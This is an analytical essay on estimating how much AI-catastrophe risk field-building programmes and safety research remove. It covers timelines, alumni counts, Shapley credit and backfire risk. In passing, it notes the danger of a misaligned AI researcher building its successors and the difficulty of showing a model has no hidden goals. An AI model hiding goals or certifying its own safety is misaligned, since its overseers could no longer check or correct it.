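The model counts all 29 research years on the day of payment, when no risk has yet been reduced. About 14 of them come from work done by year 5 and another 10 from work between years 5 and 10. If the critical period comes at year 5, the 15 from later work will arrive too late to affect it.

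The modellers claim only to estimate expected research, so this is not an error in the model. Converting the 29 QARYs into an expected reduction in risk would require a forecast of the critical period and a value for each research year. It would also require removing any part of the 20% discount that already reflects the chance of an early critical period. Otherwise, the calculation would discount later research twice for the same reason.

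## Student recruitment when advanced AI may arrive soon

In the hypothetical training programme, recruits have no time to contribute if the critical period comes in year 1. Outreach to students runs this risk more than most field-building, because students usually have years of education ahead of them. The objection is that if advanced AI is close, their research will come too late to count as risk reduction.

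### Three dates for automated AI research

*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares three dates by which AI systems might do all AI research and development without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates how much good a use of money or time would do if each date turned out to be right, leaving aside how likely each date is. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

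In the 2027 case, governments have changed little, no binding international agreements exist, and AI improves very fast once it automates its own research. People in AI safety are fairly rich because they hold shares in AI companies, but they don't have time to spend most of the money well. Forethought thinks outreach to high-school and college students is "much less valuable" in this case than in the other two. Most students who hear about AI safety in 2026 would still be studying at the end of 2027.

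Money and people can compound when there is more time. Donors can invest their money or spend it on recruitment, and researchers can train other researchers. Forethought cites past growth of 10–25% a year and thinks it could plausibly continue for another 10 to 20 years. Between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, a community would double at 10% a year and grow sixfold at 25%.

Those growth rates are for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, rather than AI safety itself. The movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and its committed funding grew by 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. Staff numbers at AI safety organisations have recently grown faster, by about 40% a year. But Forethought also expects governments and other donors to do more about the problem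 if they have longer to notice it, so each new recruit would add less.

Forethought recommends that people who can already do useful research or policy work focus on earlier arrival dates for advanced AI, while funders focus on dates closer to 2035. If it arrives by 2027, the shortage will probably be of skilled people, and nobody will have time to build organisations that can absorb tens of billions of dollars. By 2035 there would be time to build them, and funders might also have a longer period in which to pay for AI systems to do the research.

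Part of this advice depends on how good the future would be if people avoid an AI takeover. Forethought's two estimates put the value of that future 29% and 54% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, so someone should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by that much more there. The estimates are fragile, and Forethought says that repeating the exercise on another day could have put 2027 first. They also measure only the value of each percentage point of risk reduction, not how many points a programme removes.

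A grant for student outreach funds recruitment now to produce research later, so its value depends on advanced AI arriving later. Toby Ord, in an interview that Wiblin summarises, accepts that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, such as being more neglected, but thinks broad uncertainty about the date calls for a balanced portfolio.

### How the delay changes the example

The delay depends on whom a programme recruits and what job they take. By the Center for AI Safety's figures, a student who entered the third year of university in autumn 2026 and went on to a PhD would finish around 2034. A student who instead took an engineering job straight after graduating could start in about two years, and a professional already working in machine learning could start almost immediately.

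The invented programme assumes a two-year delay. Suppose its donor now expects the critical period sooner, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for years 1, 5 and 10, instead of 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected reduction is then

> 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.017 percentage points,

down from 0.044. The next table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer delay. The last row ignores any research during a PhD.

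| Delay before recruits start | Original forecast (points) | Earlier forecast (points) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.057 | 0.026 | 54% |
| Two years | 0.044 | 0.017 | 61% |
| Eight years | 0.008 | 0.002 | 75% |

The forecast that advanced AI will arrive sooner lowers every programme's value, and the slowest programme loses the largest share. Even under the original forecast, recruits who start after eight years are worth about a seventh as much as those who start after six months.

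The table does not account for compounding. If the 10 recruits trained others and the group grew by 25% a year once it started work, it would complete about 220 researcher-years by year 10 instead of 80. The expected reduction would be 0.106 points under the original forecast and 0.035 under the earlier one. So compounding can double the value of outreach even when the critical period is probably close, as long as the people the recruits train would not have entered the field anyway.

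A donor could also wait a year and pay only if the critical period had not come. The recruits would then start at year 3, and the expected reduction as seen from today would be

> 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.013 percentage points.

Waiting loses 0.004 points and gives the donor a 60% chance of never spending the $1 million. If the donor would otherwise spend the money on research that helps within the year, outreach should probably wait. If the donor would keep it in a bank until the critical period, the saving is worth little, because most of the money goes unspent anyway in Forethought's 2027 case.

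### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

The earliest prominent forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

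Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

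The evidence behind this change is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

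Other forecasts are much later. In March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in September 2032, according to a copy of the question kept by the Longterm Wiki. By July, their estimate was October 2032. For a less demanding Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the estimate moved from October 2027 in autumn 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026.

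The latest of these dates come from a survey in spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. There is some reason to think these dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it.

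A donor can't use any of these forecasts directly as P(t) in the formula. They describe different systems, none of which marks the critical period exactly. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas a donor has to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. A date near the middle of a forecast can also hide the chance of a much later one. In August 2026, before the METR report, Halstead gave a 20% chance that AI would still not have replaced human programmers at the leading company by 2035.

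The spread still matters a great deal for student outreach. The earlier set of probabilities in the example, with 60% on year 1, roughly suits someone who accepts the new AI Futures forecast and thinks danger would follow quickly. If the critical period came in 2050 instead, 24 years after payment, the 10 recruits could each have worked for 22 years. If they all stayed and their work kept its value, they would reduce risk by 0.22 points, about 13 times the expected reduction of 0.017.

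### Whether AI will replace the recruits

The early arrival of advanced AI also weakens the case for training people because AI may be able to do their research before they are ready to do it. AI already helps a great deal with AI research in general. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The tests covered only tasks with verifiable answers.

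Safety research also involves writing code, running experiments and choosing between ideas, so it should benefit from the same systems. It may benefit less where success is hard to check. A program can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but showing that a model has no hidden goals is much harder. Naam similarly complains that AI benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

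The case for training fewer people is that AI labour would be much easier to expand. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as it can afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting anyone. A donor who expects this might save the money for computing power. But the plan requires a period when AI can do good safety research and people can still control it. If AI improves very quickly after automating its own research, as Forethought expects in the 2027 case, that period could be short.

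The opposite argument is that AI makes each human researcher more valuable until it can replace them. If one person can direct the work of many AI systems, an extra person adds more than before. People also need to check the results, since an unsafe system can't be trusted to certify its own safety. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. On that view, competent people matter most in the last years before full automation.

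These effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose AI doubles the value of each recruit's work until year 4 and then replaces the recruits completely. They would work for two years at double value, which would reduce risk by 0.04 points if the critical period comes at year 5 or year 10. With the earlier probabilities, the expected reduction is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 points, compared with 0.017 without automation.

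The balance depends on when a recruit starts. In this example, someone who can start in six months would have three and a half years of doubled output, and someone who starts in eight years would have none. Automation is therefore a stronger argument against recruiting future PhD students than against helping experienced engineers change jobs. The argument is also weaker against training people for government or for oversight of AI companies, where part of the job is holding authority over AI systems.

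### What a deadline changes

An early critical period makes student outreach less worth funding, and can remove most of its value for students eight years from useful work. But it changes only the expected risk reduction. The realised reduction on the day of payment would be zero even if the donor were sure that the critical period was 20 years away. Excluding outreach from "risk removed so far" therefore requires an argument other than the early critical period, which applies equally to a technical project that will take two years to produce a result.

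Recording the expected figure poses a practical problem because forecasts can change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. A donor who revised the example's probabilities as sharply would have to cut the recorded benefit by more than half, so an expected reduction should be recorded with the date of its forecast.

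## Training programmes, career counts and double counting

The hypothetical programme brings in 10 researchers who would not have entered the field without it. A real programme can count its former participants, but it can only estimate how many of them it added to the field. If the true number is half the estimate, the expected risk reduction is also half of what was calculated, whatever the forecast of the critical period.

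### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people who want to try safety research into small teams, each with a research lead. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, with topics ranging from interpretability to copyright litigation. The organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess the camp's impact. The camp's funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, gives a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for roughly every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. At that price, the invented programme's $1 million would bring in 33 to 83 researchers instead of 10.

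Arb tracked what participants did after the camp. Sam Holton, who worked on the assessment, trusted the data from camps four to six most. Earlier camps met in person, when AI safety was a more obscure interest, so they probably attracted people who were already committed to it. To keep the estimate conservative, Arb ignored effects it couldn't measure well, such as any benefit to the research leads. Tracking only shows who became a researcher, so whether the camp caused it has to be judged separately.

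One forum user asked how the camp compared with the programmes in the Center for AI Safety's model, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Holton assumed that each new researcher would do 10 such years of research, and used the higher cost:

> 10 QARYs per researcher ÷ $30,000 per researcher ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million

A commenter pointed out two problems. Holton had ignored the Center's much lower weight for engineers. And at the Center's 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five years of research today, so nobody could produce 10. Holton then assumed that half the recruits would become scientists, ignored the engineers, and reduced 10 years of work to about 4.5:

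> 333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

Holton added that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve this estimate, which makes it about 38. At $12,000 per researcher, it would be about 95. Holton thought the first estimate was close to the Center's figure for MLSS, its summer course for undergraduates, but the published figure is 19. All these conversions also depend on the 10-year career length that Holton assumed for the comparison.

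### What alumni figures can show

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, initially for 12 weeks. It has supported more than 500 people since late 2021. In a 2026 call for applicants, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. In another announcement for the same year, MATS gives the first figure as about 80% of alumni in general.

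BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. 80,000 Hours does not credit BlueDot with all of these careers. Using an illustrative rather than measured figure, it argues that even if the courses made each person only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers.

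About 14% of the people BlueDot reached now work in AI safety, compared with 80% of MATS alumni. A selective fellowship like MATS attracts people who are already close to a career in safety, so the difference doesn't show that MATS is more effective.

The counts also overlap. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at just over 1,000 people in 2025, so BlueDot's alumni alone would account for nearly all of it. If the 80% applied to everyone MATS has supported, that would add another 400. Different definitions of the field may explain some of the excess, but many people have probably attended both programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10% later did another fellowship. Around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, but the analysis didn't estimate how many would have been doing so without a fellowship.

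*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* counts a placement as adding someone to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Suppose 100 alumni find jobs. If 50 would have found them anyway, and employers could have filled 30 of the other 50 jobs equally well, the programme has added 20 people to the field, although its placement figure is 100.

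80,000 Hours thinks the second condition often holds, because the best candidate for a safety job is much better than the next best, especially in senior roles. The condition is less likely to hold for junior researchers. Two organisations that run training programmes estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, nearly twice the number who worked in the field a year earlier.

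MATS has surveyed its alumni about the first condition. It reported that 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, responded in 2024. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Another 10% said the fellowship had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are more useful than job titles, but someone who answered "possibly" could have meant a probability of 10%. Alumni who didn't reply may have benefited less than those who did.

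Helping someone start sooner is worth much less than adding a whole career. One person quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but credited a grant and a fellowship with making them useful much sooner. If the invented programme's 10 recruits would have started a year later without it, the programme would add only 10 researcher-years, and only if the critical period came at year 5 or year 10. The expected reduction would be 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 points instead of 0.044.

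### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Comparing the people a programme accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give better evidence. There appears to be no published study of this kind for an AI safety programme.

The data needed to compare accepted and rejected applicants probably exist. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. MATS scored the applications, about 600 people advanced to the last stage, and mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer are probably similar to those who narrowly received one. If the accepted applicants are more likely to work in AI safety two years later, the fellowship is a plausible reason.

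If 80% of the accepted group and 65% of the rejected group were working in the field by then, the fellowship would have added about 15 people for every 100 fellows, not 80. A study would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is more than a single MATS cohort provides. It would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. Some of the rejected group would have joined other fellowships, so the study would partly compare MATS with its competitors. It also wouldn't show whether employers could have hired someone equally good instead.

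The same analysis covers a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so it treats the answers as evidence about the upper limit of the fellowship's effect. Even as an upper limit, they deserve little weight, because the text puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the table gives 83–100%.

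### When 80,000 Hours counted a changed career

80,000 Hours has tried several rules for counting career changes. Under its 2015 rule, described in *New definition of a significant plan change*, it counted a change when someone said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. A student who had planned to become an academic and now wanted to enter politics counted before applying for any job.

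80,000 Hours estimated its total impact by multiplying the number of changes by the average value of a change. It estimated that value separately every year or two, and at that point considered whether other groups would have caused the same changes. Its rule for what counted as a change replaced an older one that required a 20% shift in a person's confidence about a career, cause or next step. 80,000 Hours dropped the older rule because such shifts were hard to measure and the definition did not separate causing a change from receiving credit for it.

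Another weakness of a simple count was that some changes were worth over 100 times as much as others, and the least important made up most of the total. 80,000 Hours therefore weighted them, so that a change rated 10 counted as much as 10 changes rated 1. A typical change rated 1 was a person pledging part of their income to charity because of 80,000 Hours. In an appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours reported an average of 130 weighted changes a month over the previous three months. It later listed its use of this target as a mistake, because it would have found some of the problems earlier if it had thought more about its plans and metrics.

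80,000 Hours switched to two other measures in 2019. One counts people who have taken a different job or graduate course, if there is at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 met this standard. If the chance was exactly 30% for each of them, 80,000 Hours caused about 80 of the 266 changes. The new rule resembles Gavi's, which counts future benefits only after the vaccination.

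The other measure uses detailed case studies to estimate the extra years of valuable work. A former head of impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours considered it the best single metric so far, but listed serious problems with it. Results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce, and raters often disagree. 80,000 Hours also can't publish the case studies, so donors can't check them.

### What brought people into the field

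In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people about what had influenced their careers. Most of the 217 respondents were involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. The survey was by invitation, and most invitations went to people whose careers staff or advisers expected to be especially valuable.

Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports that respondents dividing credit among 34 named influences gave 60–70% to organisations, 20–30% to books and other content, and 10–20% to local groups and discussion platforms. When a different question also let respondents credit individuals they had talked to, organisations received about 40% and individuals 30%. The two questions aren't fully comparable, but an organisation's share evidently depends on who else is on the list, and friends who give good career advice don't publish impact reports.

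In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to name their four most important influences, without giving them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS, which was then less than two years old. The most common answers alone add up to more than 400 mentions, so if every programme and author counted each person who named them, the combined total would exceed the number of people surveyed.

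Both surveys reached mainly people who had stayed. Rose describes the 2020 results as mostly "data about success stories", with very little about people who left or were put off by the field. The surveys therefore can't show what share of participants a programme influenced, or how many it drove away.

### Two claims on one reduction

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how one result can have several causes. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone handed him the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. A grant paid for part-time safety research in 2022, he joined MATS in early 2023, and he then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. MATS lists Apollo among the organisations its fellows have founded. The person who handed him the book, the grantmaker, MATS and Apollo's own donors could all be right in saying that Apollo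 wouldn't exist without them.

Suppose that in the invented programme one donor pays for the training, another later pays the salaries, and nobody else would have paid for either. The research requires both, so each donor correctly calculates a counterfactual effect of 0.044 percentage points. Adding the two claims gives 0.088 percentage points, twice the actual effect.

The first donor's figure also understates the cost of the reduction. The calculation gives an expected 44 researcher-years before the critical period. If each costs $100,000 in salary, the second donor will spend $4.4 million on average. The first donor claims 0.044 points for $1 million, but that reduction costs $5.4 million in total.

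The simplest remedy is to enter the 0.044 once and list both donors beside it. This is enough for anyone who wants to know how much risk AI safety spending has removed in total. In practice, programmes would have to share their alumni lists so that a researcher claimed by three of them is counted only once.

Donors who want to divide the credit can use the Shapley value, which is each party's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the parties could join. A party's marginal contribution is how much the total rises when it joins. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value measures impact better than the counterfactual effect does.

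| Order of joining | Training adds (points) | Salaries add (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, then salaries | 0 | 0.044 |
| Salaries, then training | 0.044 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The shares always add up to the total, and parties that contribute equally get equal credit, as EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains.

Adding counterfactual effects can also give too small a total. Suppose two donors are each ready to pay all the salaries, and two organisations are each ready to provide all the training. Any one of the four could drop out without changing the result, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the 0.044-point reduction is real. The Shapley value gives each party a quarter of that reduction because their roles are symmetric.

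Shapley shares depend on how one divides the parties. If separate organisations run a training course and a fellowship, and both are necessary, the course, the fellowship and the salary donor get a third of the credit each. Training then gets two-thirds in total, whereas it would get half if one organisation ran both programmes.

Shapley values can also mislead a donor who is choosing where to give. A forum commenter compared a project that would save three lives but is 99.9% certain to be funded by someone else with a project that would save one life and has no other donor. A naive Shapley calculation favours the first project because it credits the donor with half of the three lives, or 1.5, even though the donor's gift would almost certainly save no additional lives.

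*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values on the grounds that donors otherwise claim too much credit for joint work. That is a good reason to use them when several organisations report on the same past result. A donor choosing the next grant should instead estimate what other donors will do and give where the money will make the most difference.

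### Programmes at successive stages

Holton describes MATS as a next step for many people who have attended AI Safety Camp. The programmes are therefore complements, so comparing their costs per researcher doesn't show which is better. Suppose a camp costs $20,000 per person, a fellowship costs $50,000, and nobody becomes a researcher without both. The camp reports a cost of $20,000 per researcher and the fellowship reports $50,000, but each researcher costs $70,000 in total. A donor who moved all the money to the cheaper programme would produce no researchers.

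Extra money helps most at the stage that is short of places. If the camp prepares 100 people for a fellowship with 40 places, another place at the camp adds no researchers, but another place on the fellowship adds one for $50,000. If the camp prepares 40 people and the fellowship has 100 places, the next $20,000 should go to the camp. Holton hoped to model how a funder should split money between programmes that bring people into the field and programmes that speed up those already in it.

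Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue more generally, in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, that the usual methods of assessing charities assume, often wrongly, that benefits change smoothly with the scale of the work. In the example, each of the first 40 camp places produces a researcher, but the 41st produces none until someone pays for a larger fellowship.

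## Turning extra researchers into a change in the probability of catastrophe

To estimate how much risk a programme removes, people need to know both how many researchers it adds and how much each researcher-year lowers the probability of catastrophe. Even with an exact count of researchers, they have to build the second figure, such as the invented programme's 0.001 percentage points, from other guesses.

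### A calculator for one career

In April 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a calculator on the EA Forum that compares a career in AI safety with earning money to give away. He calculated that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

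The calculator starts with a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe. The student graduates in 2029 and the career ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years. Beginners produce less than the average researcher, so those years count as 1.7 average ones, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. Each doubling of the field's research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage, d. Finally, the calculator keeps only 30% of the effect, because someone equally good might have taken the job. The chain can be written as

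> doublings added = log₂(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000) ≈ 0.00016

> fall in risk = 0.75% × [1 − (1 − d)^0.00016] × 0.3

If d is 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 0.0000019 percentage points. The calculator multiplies this reduction by about 90 billion present and future people, then by $4,000 per life, GiveWell's approximate cost of saving one.

The post uses 5% as the default for d, citing a forum commenter who suggested 5–10%. In a later reply, the student described the assumption as a 7% fall per doubling of staff. Neither figure reproduces his published total career value of $13.6 million. With the post's other inputs, the total is $6.8 million at 5% and $9.6 million at 7%, and d has to be about 10% to match the published value. The spreadsheet may include a step that the post leaves out.

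Doubling staff is also different from doubling research. Adding one person to a field of 1,100 increases staff by 0.09%, but adding 1.7 years of research to 15,000 increases research by only 0.011%. The extra researcher is therefore eight times as valuable if the 7% applies to doubling staff rather than research.

The student's largest error was in the probability of catastrophe. He attributed his figure of 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The post had also cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that does not exist. Replacing 0.75% with 25% raises the value of the career 33-fold, from $13.6 million to about $450 million.

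He left the post unchanged but added a warning that he no longer knew where the 0.75% had come from, thought other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. He advised anyone using the calculator to enter their own numbers. The Samotsvety member was more favourable, saying that an independent estimate had come out in the same range as the corrected spreadsheet. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the arithmetic, but both estimates could easily rest on the same guess about d.

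The next table applies these assumptions to the invented programme, whose recruits complete 44 researcher-years on average before the critical period. It treats the recruits as average researchers whose places nobody else would have filled. The lowest probability, 0.38%, is superforecasters' estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 3% is the student's "very sceptical" value for d.

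| Probability of catastrophe | d = 3% (points) | d = 7% (points) | d = 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.00005 | 0.00012 | 0.00017 |
| 0.75% | 0.00010 | 0.00023 | 0.00033 |
| 25% | 0.0032 | 0.0077 | 0.011 |

The highest result is about 230 times the lowest, but is still only a quarter of the 0.044 points calculated in the first section. If d is 7%, a researcher-year is worth at most 0.0007 points, even if catastrophe is certain, so it cannot reach 0.001. McAleese, however, guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one point. Divided among 1,100 full-time staff, that is 0.0009 points each, close to the invented figure. So two sets of guesses from people who take the risk seriously can differ by a factor of five or more, even before considering a particular programme.

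### When safety work may raise the risk

Every number in that table is a reduction, but one reader thought the calculator's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. The reader believed that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise, and that theoretical work with no direct commercial use would have been better. The reader also suspected, less confidently, that experiments on current models draw people away from problems that matter more for much stronger systems.

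Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a natural example. It was Christiano's first candidate for a useful safety technique, but it also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which people will pay for. Anyone who counts the method as a reduction in risk has to decide how to account for the money and competition that followed.

A field of 1,100 people does 1.7 person-years of research in about 14 hours, so if the calculator's new researcher brings the critical period forward by more than that, the field loses more research than the researcher adds. This holds for any probability of catastrophe and any value of d, as long as an earlier date is worse because it leaves less time for research.

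The student suggested allowing for harm by giving safety work a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. The average effect is then

> 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8% per doubling.

A one-in-ten chance of harm takes away only a fifth of the benefit if the harm and the benefit are the same size, which they may not be. If the harmful case raised the risk by 90% per doubling, the average effect would be zero.

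The reader who raised the objection was not very interested in the new parameter. They replied that people should not start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same. That seems right to me as a criticism of the arithmetic.

90/10 treats harm as a matter of chance, but researchers can often tell in advance whether a result will be more useful for controlling a model or for selling it.

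It also matters whether the 10% describes individual projects or the whole approach. If one project in ten is harmful, a donor who funds a hundred projects can be fairly sure that they reduce risk overall. But if there is a 10% chance that the whole approach is harmful, funding more projects doesn't lower that chance, and any claim about "risk removed so far" has a 10% chance of having the wrong sign.

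Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the possibility of harm into a model that compares charitable projects across causes. The model simulates each project many times, and in each run the project randomly works, does nothing or backfires. It assigns AI projects a "nontrivial chance by default" of raising the risk they were meant to reduce.

The percentages in circulation come from forum users who copied them out of the model. For a small project on AI misalignment, one user reported a 96.4% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. For a much larger project, the reported chance of no effect is 97.3%, with the same split. One user understood the harm to be 30% as large as the benefit. On that reading, the small project's average effect is

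> 3.6% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 2.2% of the full benefit,

compared with 2.5% if nobody allowed for harm. The loss is about an eighth, less than in the student's version. A developer of the model asked users to take all the defaults lightly, so the agreement that harm makes only a modest difference to the average is weak evidence.

Rethink Priorities found that when the model allows for a long future, whether a project's expected value is positive or negative changes from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next, and the answer stabilizes only after billions. A forum user noted that nearly all the results turned negative under the weightings meant for donors who want to avoid making things worse.

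Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether adding safety-minded researchers raised or lowered the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic is an example. Dario Amodei, who had co-written an influential paper on AI safety problems, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. It is now one of the leading developers. The favourable reading is that somebody was going to build these models anyway, and it is better that some of the builders worry about the danger, pay for safety research and can show competitors that precautions are affordable. But the company also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, so its founders may have sped up the race they worried about.

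The available figures fit both readings. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a preprint on how AI companies divide their computing power, cites company documents in which safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. The company's spending on computing doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Six percent of such a large budget may be more safety research than any nonprofit could fund, but the rest of the budget mostly makes AI more capable. On McAleese's guess, if Anthropic's existence brought the critical period forward by a year, its research and influence would have to lower the risk by more than one point to make up for it. A training programme will normally count a graduate who joins Anthropic's safety team as a success, whichever reading is correct.

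### What a risk estimate already assumes

Even if the sign and size of a programme's effect were known, subtracting the effect from a published estimate of the risk could count the same benefit twice, because many estimates already allow for future safety work.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century at one in six. That includes a 10% chance of one from AI, which he breaks down into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that one in six is "not a business as usual estimate", and that his figure would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks.

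Ord expects people to respond as the technology matures, partly because near misses will make its power impossible to ignore. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before pulling the trigger. Removing one bullet from a six-chamber gun lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points, so his estimate already includes that much risk reduction, most of which had not happened when he made it. Some of that reduction presumably depends on new researchers and institutions, which field-building pays for.

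An invented example shows what this does to the accounts. A forecaster thinks the risk will be 10% without a certain programme and 9% with it, and that a donor will fund it with 80% probability. The forecaster's estimate today is

> 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 10% = 9.2%.

If the donor pays, the estimate should fall from 9.2% to 9%. If the donor refuses, it should rise to 10%. Subtracting the full 1-point difference from 9.2% gives 8.2%, which counts 0.8 points twice.

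| Chance of funding already assumed | Estimate before | Estimate after payment | Correct fall (points) | Counted twice if the whole point is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 9.2% | 9% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 1 |

Only the unexpected part of the funding changes a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The donor's counterfactual effect is still one point in every row, because the risk would have been 10% if nobody had paid. So when the funding was fully expected, a donor can truthfully claim to have reduced the risk by one point even though a forecaster is right to leave the estimate unchanged. The expected reduction of 0.044 points in the first section also compares the risk with and without the funding, and is not a prediction of how much anyone's forecast will change.

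The same rule applies to the field's recent growth and to reactions by companies and governments. Someone who made a risk estimate in 2020 should lower it because of Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for 2026 only if they had expected less. If they had expected $2 billion, they should raise it. Counting what an estimate already assumed is a separate error from counting the same researcher for two funders, and a total can contain both.

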